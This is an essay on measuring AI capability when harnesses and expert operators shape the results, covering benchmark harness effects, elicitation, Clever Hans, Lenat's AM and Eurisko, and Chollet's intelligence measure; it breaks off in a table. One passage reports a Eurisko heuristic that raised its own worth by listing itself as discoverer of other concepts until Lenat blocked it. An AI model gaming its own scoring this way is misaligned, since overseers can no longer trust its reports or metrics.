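# Evaluating general AI capability when only expert operators can bring out the performance

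## What a score measures: model, harness and operator

AI evaluation means giving an AI system tasks and scoring the results. Companies use the scores to compare products, and governments use them to judge risks. A score usually appears as one percentage beside the system's name, but it also depends on how the system is run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the same language model on the same set of unfamiliar puzzle games, 62.7% with one piece of surrounding software and 99.9% with another.

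The software made the difference there, but in other cases it is an operator who knows which problems to give the AI, how to phrase them and which of several answers to keep. When an impressive result depends on such an operator, it is unclear how much of it to credit to the AI and what results people without that skill should expect.

### The parts of a score

Suppose a café owner uses an AI product to draw up next week's staff schedule. The model is the trained AI, which turns text into more text. The harness is the software around it, which gives it prompts, memory, tools and rules for acting. Here the harness loads the staff's availability, lets the model look up last year's sales, and sends back any schedule that violates the law on rest breaks. A designer built the harness before the owner opened the product. The owner is the operator, the person who asks, steers, selects or checks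 while the system is in use. In research, the same person is often both designer and operator.

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the standing instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop. Many others use the two words interchangeably. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs the test and grades the results. In this usage, an agent is a model and its harness working together, so an agent's score measures both.

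Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write that during a long task the harness controls what text the model is given at each step, how its requests reach the tools, when to retry, what to summarise as the record grows, and when to stop. They write a score as B(M, H), a function of model and harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a harness from the model's developer, Anthropic. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when all were run in the standard harness.

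Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harness often matters more than the choice of model when models of similar strength attempt long tasks. That is probably too strong as a general rule. Much of their evidence comes from leaderboards and company reports, which are more likely to include changes that worked than changes that did not. The effect also varies widely between tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how far different harnesses agree in ranking the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, and 0.151 on the web-browsing test OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.577).

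We can't simply subtract the harness's share of a score and attribute the rest to the model, because a harness may help one model more than another. *MedicalHarness* (2026) includes this interaction when it splits the variation in scores into four parts: model, harness, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a small example from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. Switching to a harness that shows the model worked examples tripled the gap between two Anthropic models. With 15 tasks run once each, this amounts to a few tasks, but this kind of effect makes the model's own score hard to isolate.

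This is one reason to distinguish performance from capability. Performance is what a system did under stated conditions, while capability is what it could do under suitable conditions, which evaluators can only infer. A single performance can understate capability. For example, the café owner's first request might produce a schedule with nobody to open up on Saturday, but the next schedule might be fine after the owner adds a line about who holds keys.

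Elicitation is deliberate work to get a model's best performance, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), testing guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses the term a little more loosely. It says evaluators should bring out as much ability as their question requires, which is not always the model's maximum. It warns that too little elicitation hides abilities, and that elicitation fitted too closely to the test's questions gives a score that will not recur elsewhere.

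*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a class, although the papers tested particular models. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor treat a capability claim that omits the elicitation as a claim about one test configuration. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the model or the person running it caused a reported failure.

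### Where an expert can contribute

An expert can improve the result at five points, and the final output may show no trace of most of them.

1. Choosing the task. The café owner has learned to hand over the schedule and keep the hiring decisions. In a formal test this power lies with whoever writes the questions. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, another programming test, which turned up a fault of this sort: a task could ask for a script without naming a location for the file, while the grader looked for it in one particular place. A competent agent could fail through no fault of its own.
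2. Building the harness. The check on rest breaks is a piece of legal knowledge that the designer supplied. The model need not have it.
3. Wording and steering the request. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, rewrote the instructions for 39 tasks in many ways and tested 20 models on them. One task was to write a word without a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the request cost one model 28 points of accuracy on average, and gained a larger model of the same family 46. These were small models by present standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Steering can add much more than wording does, since each correction from the operator brings new information.
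4. Selecting among outputs. Suppose a model gets a task right 75% of the time, independently on each attempt. In three attempts, at least one is right about 98% of the time, and all three are right about 42% of the time. Evaluators write these two measures as pass@3 and pass^3. But 98% is the success rate of an operator who can tell which attempt is right. One who picks blindly stays at 75%.
5. Recognising that an output is good. This matters even when there is only one. An odd-looking schedule with two short shifts in place of a long one may be just what the lunchtime rush needs, and a new manager might throw it out.

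Producing a good output and recognising one are different skills. Sometimes it takes an expert to get a good output that anyone could check. For example, a model might produce a schedule that respects the restrictions of twelve employees only after careful prompting, but anyone with the list of restrictions can verify it. In other cases, anyone can get a good output by asking, but only an expert can tell that it is good. Automatic graders can also fail to recognise good outputs. In a flight-booking problem Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the customer than the test's author had foreseen, but the test counted it as a failure.

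What an evaluator should vary depends on how hard the answers are to check. When software can check them easily, an unskilled operator can make up for clumsy prompting with many attempts. But when only an expert can check them, more attempts just give a naive user (an operator with little skill in the task, in using AI, or in both) more answers to misjudge. An experiment in which novices ask the questions and specialists grade the answers will miss the difficulty of recognizing a correct answer, because the specialists do that for the novices.

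### The best, the typical and the hostile operator

Zhang and colleagues' B(M, H) has no place for the person at the keyboard. To add one, write P(model, operator, task) for the performance that a given operator gets from a given model on a given task, with the harness held fixed and stated. P could be accuracy or the chance of success, between 0 and 1. Let O be a stated set of operators. A score could then answer any of these questions:

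- What does the system do with the best operator? This is the maximum of P(model, *o*, task) over all *o* in O.
- What does it do with a typical one? This is the average of P(model, *o*, task) over O, with each kind of operator weighted by how common it is.
- What does it do with a hostile questioner, someone trying to make it fail or expose its limits? This is the minimum of P(model, *o*, task) over O, provided O includes such people.

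One number cannot serve every reader, because the scores that different readers need can be far apart. Mizrahi and colleagues computed each model's maximum and average scores over different prompt wordings, which can stand in for operators who differ only in phrasing. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum, at 0.74, but their averages were 0.17 and 0.15. The paper also offers a combined score that rewards a high maximum and penalises its distance from the average. This may be useful for choosing a chatbot, but it merges two results that different readers need separately.

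A risk assessor needs to know the best performance any operator can get from a model. If a model could help someone build a weapon, one skilled person's success is enough to do the harm, even if most people get nowhere and the average score is low. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore asks evaluators to make elicitation a core part of their work, to bring out dangerous capabilities as well as beneficial ones. NAAIMES suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. When the danger is that a model is too capable, the worst case for the public is the model's best performance, so the term "worst-case" can mislead.

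Buyers and regulators mostly need the average score, weighted towards the people who will use the product. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, names procurement among the decisions that evaluations should inform, and concedes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. A company that builds one fixed instruction into its product is an exception. It can search for the best wording and use that for everyone, so the relevant figure is the maximum score over wordings, as Mizrahi and colleagues note. An average can also hide a group of users for whom the system hardly works. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) partly addresses this with a method that estimates the spread of scores over 100 prompt templates, using about as much compute as two ordinary runs. An evaluator can then report a low quantile beside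 the median.

Someone testing robustness needs the minimum score across wordings, because it shows how badly a model can perform. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the worst wording of a query was hard to predict in experiments on ChatGPT and six open models. The tester therefore has to search for it, and the lowest score found so far only shows that the true minimum is no higher. Similarly, the highest score found so far only shows that the true maximum is no lower.

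In its ARIA pilot, NIST (2025) varied the operator while testing the same applications. It used a fixed list of prompts, then ordinary people pursuing realistic goals, and then people instructed to break the application's rules. On a risk scale where 10 is the worst, a meal planner scored 6.30 with the fixed prompts, 2.80 with the ordinary users and 3.39 with the hostile testers. A travel planner scored 0.72, 2.36 and 2.88. So the fixed prompts made the meal planner look much riskier than the sessions with people did, and the travel planner much safer. Each application's overall score equals the highest of its three scores, so it is a worst-case score even if it isn't labelled as one. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST official Mark Przybocki said that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient".

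The set O needs to be stated because the maximum over every conceivable operator means almost nothing. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single fixed Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt in the proof is a program made of elementary instructions (move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction, halt), which the network carries out one at a time in its written working. Qiu and colleagues designed this network for the proof and assumed exact arithmetic, so the theorem does not describe any commercial model. But it shows the limiting case, in which the operator has solved the problem and the network merely runs the solution. A useful maximum therefore has to limit what operators may know and how much they may put in. The minimum over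 every conceivable operator is also uninformative, since an operator who types nothing gets nothing out of any system.

### What "general" adds

How general a system is and how much it depends on an expert operator are separate questions. General capability is the ability to handle many kinds of task, including ones that neither the system nor its designers prepared for. A pocket calculator works for almost anyone but does very little. A chatbot that could draft a café's schedule, lease and menu, but only for an owner with years of practice in prompting, would be broad and still depend on an expert. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not count GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score as proof of this ability, partly because the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals.

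The two requirements interact when someone fits the setup to the task. If one way of setting up the request scores 0.9 on task A and 0.1 on task B, and another has the reverse scores, an expert who sees each task first and picks the matching setup averages 0.9. Anyone who has to use one setup for both tasks averages 0.5. In general, picking the best setup for each task never gives a lower average than using the best single setup for all of them. The difference, 0.4 here, is the value of knowing which setup suits which task, and the expert supplied that knowledge. The lower figure is therefore safer for a claim about the model's own generality, unless the model could have chosen the setup itself.

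## Early cases: Clever Hans, AM and Eurisko

The best-known experiment on whether a performance comes from the performer or its operator is the psychologist Oskar Pfungst's study of a stallion called Hans. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, was showing Hans to visitors. The horse seemed to read, spell, add and know the calendar, and gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. Pfungst set out to learn where the answers came from.

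### Blinding the questioner

Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* (1907) that the horse's success depended heavily on who was asking. Hans responded more or less readily to about forty people, but reliably only to von Osten and a Mr. Schillings. Pfungst therefore befriended the horse until it answered him as well as it answered them. He could then serve as the skilled operator himself and control what the operator knew.

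Pfungst worked mostly in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard, to keep out distractions. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it, so that fatigue or an off day could not explain Hans's failures. To test reading, for example, someone held up a card so that only Hans could see the number on it, and the questioner asked him to tap that number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Then they repeated the problem with the sum known to both.

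| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

In a spelling test, Pfungst knew the positions of only two letters, A and S, in the table Hans used. Hans got those two right and every other letter wrong.

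The horse was therefore getting information from the questioner, and Pfungst next tested whether he was getting it by sight. He fitted Hans with large blinders and asked for numbers that he knew. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see Pfungst, and 6% of 35 when he could not. In another 11 trials Hans strained to see him, and it was unclear whether he had succeeded; 18% of those answers were correct. Pfungst varied knowledge and visibility in separate series, so he had no figure for a questioner who neither knew the answer nor could be seen. That gap hardly matters, because either change alone reduced Hans's accuracy to about chance.

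The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. They did this without knowing it. Observers with stopwatches confirmed that the jerk usually came before the horse's response, though von Osten's movements were so slight that the first measurements on him were poor. Pfungst could also get right or wrong answers at will by making or suppressing the movement. People who got poor results from Hans jerked their heads too early, too late or not at all, so the apparent skill of those who handled him well was largely a matter of timing this movement.

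Earlier tests had gone wrong because the blinding was incomplete. In one series of calendar questions Hans got 4 of 14 right, but his keeper, who knew those dates, turned out to be standing nearby. Hans also failed on more remote dates, which the keeper could not work out. Von Osten preferred smaller blinders, which left it unclear in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans could see. If we count those as trials in which he could not see, as von Osten did, his accuracy without sight is about 53%, and he seems not to need his eyes.

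Von Osten also had experiments to support his own theory, that Hans could hear the questions he spoke inwardly. When he blocked the supposed sound by covering his mouth or the horse's ears, 19 of 20 answers were wrong. When he left the sound a way through, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated these tests and got correct answers even with the sound blocked, which astonished von Osten. Pfungst attributed the original results to autosuggestion. By his account, von Osten expected the horse to fail and the horse responded to his expectations, so the experiments had supported a false theory even though von Osten was honest and had years of experience.

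The design works because it removes only the questioner's knowledge of the answer. His voice, his patience, his carrots and the horse's trust in him stay the same, so if Hans had been able to count but needed a familiar handler to show it, his accuracy would have survived. The test therefore separates an operator who helps a system show an ability from one who supplies the answer. Hans really could read movements too small for most people to notice, but that helped him with arithmetic only when someone nearby already knew the answer.

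### AM and the knowledge in its rules

Blinding is harder when the task is to discover something, because there may be no fixed answer to hide. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat ran into a related problem as a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat wrote out the conversation a group of experts might have while building a particular program, then coded each expert as a small module with just the facts it needed for its lines. The modules produced the program but could do nothing else. Lenat concluded that knowing the result in advance had made it too easy to reach, so he decided to build a system without a predetermined goal.

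*AM*, Lenat's thesis (1976), describes a program of the same name that explored elementary mathematics, starting from 115 concepts such as sets, equality and union. Each concept was a record with about two dozen slots, including its definition, examples and worth. Most slots started empty, and AM worked by filling them, guided by about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. An agenda listed possible tasks, each with reasons and a priority. AM repeatedly took the task with the best reasons, gathered the heuristics that applied to its concept, and ran them within a limit on time and memory. The heuristics could fill the slot, define a new concept, or add tasks to the agenda.

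AM reached prime numbers by applying a series of heuristics. It looked for pairs of equal sets, found few, and applied a heuristic for loosening conditions that are rarely met. Loosening "equal" gave "of the same length", a precursor of number. Later, when AM had multiplication, another heuristic, to study the inverse of an interesting operation, led it to the divisors of a number. A third was to look at extreme cases, and the numbers with the fewest divisors include the primes. AM also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, though it could not prove anything. By Lenat's count, it defined about 200 new concepts, of which some 130 were defensible and about two dozen significant.

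A user could interrupt a run and tell AM, for instance, that sets were more interesting than numbers. Lenat writes that every discovery he reports came from a run without any guidance. He estimates that good guidance made AM two or three times faster, but he did not think that a fair comparison, because the user was steering with hindsight. If we accept this, AM needed little from its operator during a run. It may have depended more on its designer. Lenat notes in a footnote that if the program's author already knew an idea, the heuristics he wrote might unconsciously encode a path to it.

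After rebuilding parts of AM and its successor at MIT, Haase (1987) examined the most important step on that path, from sets to numbers, in *Discovery Systems*. The step relied on a routine called CANONIZE. Given the ideas "equal" and "same length", it replaced every element of a collection with the symbol T, so that any two collections of the same length became identical. The output was a class of bags of Ts. Lenat named this class "Numbers", and Haase argues that the name supplied the connection between these tokens and the idea of number. He grants that this could be dismissed as a philosophical complaint. It is harder to dismiss his finding that CANONIZE could recognise only a handful of patterns fixed in advance, could not work on its own output, and was used exactly once. Because that one use came at the turning point of the run, CANONIZE may well have been written with that step in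 mind.

However, AM kept returning to numbers with unusually many divisors, and Lenat can't have been steering it towards them, because he considered them a waste of time next to the primes. When AM factored these numbers into primes, it found a regularity, and Lenat built a small theory on it. He later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity. But the theory was Lenat's own work, not AM's, and he says that AM's very best ideas came to fruition only when a human worked on them by hand.

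He also came close to testing AM on an unprepared domain. He gave it definitions of points, lines, angles and triangles, with no new heuristics, and AM derived congruent and similar triangles. This is decent evidence that the heuristics were not just tailored to number theory. However, it is one trial, and the same person chose the new concepts, debugged them for about ten hours and judged the results.

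In a critique also titled *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program to illustrate a general fault of AI research: people built large, impressive programs without stating clearly what made them work. They wrote that AM's performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure. In their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted in a collection, they warn that a program's written theory may not match its code, yet readers take the program's success as support for the theory. AM's printed account and code did differ. Lenat conceded that several printed rules often shared one piece of code, so that by one way of counting AM had about 150 rules rather than 243. He also accepted that he had not described some of the rules in enough detail, but maintained that his account of the control structure was accurate. He agreed with the critics' general point and regretted only that they had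 used his program to make it.

Lenat and Brown's reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, appeared directly after the critique in the same journal. They make a larger concession in it, that the reasons for AM's success had become clear only afterwards. Lenat had already given the main reason in *EURISKO* (1983). AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of code in Lisp, its programming language. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short mathematical function often gives another meaningful one. When Lenat altered heuristics in the same way, which have no such relationship with Lisp, the results were almost always useless. Lenat and Brown therefore ask where the meaning of a machine's discoveries "really resides", and give a crucial role to the way knowledge is represented.

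This shifts much of the credit from the program's search to the designer's choice of language and subject. It also fits the way AM's results worsened over time. Lenat told Johnson that after about 200 discoveries, the share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10% as AM moved away from the set theory its heuristics suited.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure" because nobody ran the follow-up studies that would explain it. Some of those studies would have been difficult. Lenat wanted to measure each heuristic's contribution, but he had combined many of them in the code and could not trace them separately. He notes an easier kind of study, in which outsiders could have rated AM's output, as psychiatrists had rated transcripts from PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Showing raters the bags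 of Ts without the label "Numbers" would have revealed how much the label affected their ratings. *Learning from am* (Ritchie, 1991) reports that very little work had built on AM and that others had found its behaviour hard to replicate or extend.

### Eurisko and the 60/40 split

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could revise its own heuristics as well as its concepts. Its most famous success was in the war game Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship has about 50 design parameters and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so nobody could try every combination. Unlike mathematical discovery, the game also had a clear winner.

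Lenat entered the game's rules by hand as 146 concepts and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko varied the fleet's design and simulated battles, which took 2 to 30 minutes each. After a battle it compared the winner and loser, proposed design rules that would have favoured the winner, and checked them against recorded battles. If several rules passed, it built a fleet for each and set the fleets against each other. Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles. By 1983 the work had taken 1,300 hours of computing.

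The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Almost all the human players brought about twenty fast ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, Eurisko's side lost 50 ships and the opponent lost all of its ships. The program had also found quirks in the rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, which left 100 after the first hit, still enough to run the ship.

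Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982. The second win is better evidence that the program had learned something reusable, because the new rules made many of the old designs illegal while most of its general heuristics still applied. One such heuristic was to choose a nearly, but not fully, extreme design. However, a similar though less extreme fleet took second place in 1981, so other entrants could find at least part of the winning idea.

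Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run. He deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. At that rate, 1,300 hours would mean about a hundred reviews. He concluded that credit for the win should be split "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that "neither party could have won alone".

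The statement is unusually candid, but it's hard to say what the 60/40 figure measures. Lenat writes in the same passage that Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, so it can't be a share of the ideas. He says he appreciated the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time. The figure fits two very different kinds of dependence on him. If he mainly saved time, Eurisko might have won alone on a faster computer, but if it would never have kept some of the crucial designs without him, it might not have won at all.

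We can try to derive the split from chances of winning. Let the pair's chance be 1, Lenat's chance without Eurisko be *L*, and Eurisko's chance without Lenat be *E*. The Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory, averages what a party adds when it arrives first with what it adds when it arrives second. Lenat adds *L* if he is first and 1 − *E* if he is second, so his share is (*L* + 1 − *E*)/2. If neither could have won alone, *L* and *E* are both zero and the split is 50/50. For a 60/40 split, Lenat's solo chance would have to be 20 percentage points higher than Eurisko's. Lenat didn't calculate his figure this way, and it was surely a rough impression, but the percentage and the remark beside it don't follow from each other.

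"Eurisko alone" is also ambiguous. Lenat drew his 60/40 conclusion from the nightly runs and morning reviews, which were his work as an operator, but he was also the designer. He had written the 146 concepts and the starting fleet, and he says that the program's way of inferring rules used no new technique and owed its apparent power to a representation well suited to rules for designing Traveller ships. His share would be considerably larger if this design work counted as his contribution, and would include only the reviews if it counted as part of Eurisko.

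Eurisko's own records can't reliably show whether Lenat or the program deserves credit for a discovery. Each concept had a slot for its creator, which could hold the name of a person or a heuristic. One heuristic rose almost to the maximum worth by entering its own name as a discoverer of other valuable concepts, and Lenat had to stop the program from modifying some of its code to prevent this. Source code for AM and Eurisko has since been found in the archived files of Stanford's AI laboratory, so other people can inspect what Lenat built in. The code is less useful for identifying what he removed, since a heuristic deleted in 1981 may have left no trace.

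More runs would have answered the question better than any record. Lenat had a battle simulator, so he could compare fleets without a tournament. He could have run Eurisko again from the same starting fleet for the same number of hours, once with nobody weeding its heuristics and once with a reviewer who knew neither the program nor the game. He could also have used his review time to improve a fleet by hand, with the simulator but without Eurisko. Matches between the resulting fleets would have shown how much his reviews added and whether someone without his expertise could have done them as well.

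## When expert-dependent success is evidence of general capability

If Eurisko's fleet had lost without Lenat's morning reviews, the loss would still have had two possible explanations. Lenat might have supplied an ability the program lacked, or he might only have removed obstacles to an ability it already had, as a quiet room does for a student in an exam. The same two explanations are possible whenever a language model succeeds for an expert and fails for everyone else. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already relies on a theory of what it means to be capable at a task, and that many evaluators don't state theirs.

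Much of the disagreement over expert-dependent results comes from two theories of capability. The first is that a model is capable of whatever an expert can get out of it. The second is that a model should be credited only with what remains after subtracting the expert's contribution.

### What a failure leaves open

The argument for crediting the model starts from the fact that success is stronger evidence than failure. A solution shows that the model can solve the problem with that prompt, however long an expert took to find the wording. When a model fails, the prompt may be at fault, and there are always more prompts to try. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation made a much larger difference on some agent tasks than changing the model version. A failure under one casual prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model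 lacks the capability.

Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish performance from competence, the knowledge or capacity behind it. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines, and he draws on examples from psychology. In puppet shows, babies stared longer at objects floating in the air than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests they know that unsupported things fall. Babies still drop their favourite toys, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands.

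The psychologists acted as expert operators. They needed skill to devise the test, but nobody credits them with the babies' knowledge of gravity, because the babies could not have learned from the show that objects fall.

The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak English, but that could be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. A failure is much stronger evidence that the ability is missing once an experimenter has ruled out the most plausible alternative explanation. In a similar case that Firestone gives for machines, nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same, although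 they only had to answer "same" or "different".

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, stress that performance can overstate or understate competence. A student who cheats can do well without knowing the material, and a nervous student who knows it can do badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers studying language models almost always worry about the first problem and forget the second. The experiments they collect support this complaint to very different degrees, because the models got very different amounts of help.

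In the cleanest case, the model got more computation and no other help. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can take more or fewer internal steps before it produces a word. They tested it on a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks into jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few steps but "glow sticks" after more. The extra steps gave it no new information, so the right answer must have come from the model.

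Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether models could tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". Comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences often gave better results than asking it which sentence was better English. This is also good evidence for a hidden ability, since the comparison gives the model no hint about which sentence is correct.

Earlier work had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Including examples makes the comparison with people fairer. However, the result is weaker evidence about what the models could do alone, because the examples may teach them something about the task as well as show what the tester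 wants.

The most doubtful case is letter puzzles, where the solver continues a pattern such as ABC to ABE. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting letter positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. They may be right that counting is a separate skill from analogy, but the tool does part of the work, so success with it should be credited to the model and the tool together.

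*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reasonably concludes from cases like these that an isolated failure rarely rules out a capacity for which there is otherwise good evidence. The requirement for other evidence is essential, because without it people could excuse every failure by blaming the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a single success does not establish a capacity either. The asymmetry between success and failure is therefore real but narrow, since one success shows only that this model, with this prompt, did this task once.

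### What a model could do if it tried

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a stronger definition from philosophy, under which a model is capable of X if "trying" to do X would reliably lead to success. Similarly, we say that a pianist on a train can play the piano because she would play if she sat down at one and tried.

"Trying" has a behavioural meaning here. A model tries to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. An evaluator can test this by checking that the answer changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same otherwise. Suppose an expert gets a model to produce a correct schedule for the café. The schedule should change to fit if the evaluator moves one employee's day off, but not if the evaluator only rephrases the request. If the expert had pasted a finished schedule into the prompt, the model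 might have returned that same schedule whatever the day off, and its success would not count as evidence of general capability.

The full definition requires that the model reliably succeed whenever it tries, under some set of conditions (a prompt, a harness, a way of sampling the outputs). An expert may therefore search for the best conditions, and the evaluator sets aside outputs in which the model wasn't attempting the task. Refusals are one such case, since a model trained to decline requests for abusive text may still be able to write it. *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) gives a more harmless example. Three models wrote 300 ordinary stories and pieces of advice, none of which solved the character's problem by supernatural or unexplained means. When Shigemura asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of trials. This is only a small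 illustration, because he judged all the outputs himself and listing examples is easier than building a story around one.

The definition lets an evaluator defend almost any claim by dismissing failures as "not trying." Evaluators can guard against this by choosing the test for trying before they see the results and reporting how many outputs it excluded. If the test excludes 95 of 100 outputs, success on the remaining five is poor evidence of reliability.

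A harder problem arises when the expert's prompt contains the method rather than the answer. Suppose the expert writes out a complete procedure for scheduling: list the shifts, fill the hardest ones first, and go back a step when nobody is free. The model follows it, and its schedule changes when a day off moves but stays the same when only the wording changes, so the model passes the test and counts as capable. By the same standard, Qiu and colleagues' network, which runs whatever program the operator writes into its prompt, would count as capable of every computable task. This use of "capable" is defensible, since anyone who can follow a recipe can, in a sense, make the dish. But it's a poor basis for a claim about general capability, because working out the procedure was the part that needed generality, and the expert did that.

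### Skill that the engineer supplied

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the first ARC puzzles, begins with this problem. If an engineer works out how to solve an IQ-test item and writes the solution as a program, the program will pass, but "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper used to write out a proof.

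François Chollet thinks people mistake a machine's skill at a task for general ability because they interpret it as they would human skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and we can safely infer a general ability to learn. The inference fails for a machine because its makers can build the skill in or produce it with training data. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of simulated play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

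Chollet therefore distinguishes two kinds of generalization, the ability to handle new situations. System-centric generalization requires only that the situation be new to the system. An image classifier shows it by labeling photographs outside its training set, even if its developer had seen similar photographs and written rules for them. Developer-aware generalization requires that the situation also be new to the developer, in effect treating the developer as part of the system. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) adopts this standard for the test's official leaderboard, which covers only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test.

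Keeping tasks secret prevents designers, who are no longer involved once the test starts, from building in solutions, but it doesn't prevent an operator from supplying them during the test. An able operator can work out an unfamiliar task on the spot and pass the solution to the model in pieces, and the pair will then generalize at least as well as the operator does alone. To control for this, an evaluator has to remove the operator or limit what they may contribute.

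### How built-in knowledge lowers Chollet's score

Chollet also turned the idea into a formula. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. The basic quantity is H(*s*), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *s*. H(*s* | *t*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* when it gets *t* for free. Let Sol be the shortest program that does a task well enough. In slightly simplified notation, the score is:

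Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × D / (P + E)]

- The average covers a stated scope of tasks. Chollet thinks a score without a scope is meaningless.
- ω is the value that people place on solving the task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the courses that bring the system up to θ, so a system that gets there half the time loses about half its credit.
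- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training. It equals [H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)] / H(Sol).
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training. Chollet adds it up step by step and divides by H(Sol).
- D is developer-aware generalization difficulty. It equals H(Sol | simplest perfect training program, initial system) / H(Sol). Chollet's text calls this the share of the solution "explained" by those two things, but his formula gives the share that they leave unexplained. Only the formula's version makes D larger for harder tasks.

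Suppose a single task has a 100-bit solution, ω and θ are both 1, and training always succeeds. The system starts with 10 of those bits and training supplies another 40. The remaining 50 concern situations that come up only in the test. P is then 0.1, E is 0.4 and D is 0.5, so the score is 0.5 / 0.5, or 1.

Suppose the designer adds 30 bits of relevant knowledge before training. If the effects of the bits add together, the total effect depends on which 30 bits they are.

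| Version of the system | P | E | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
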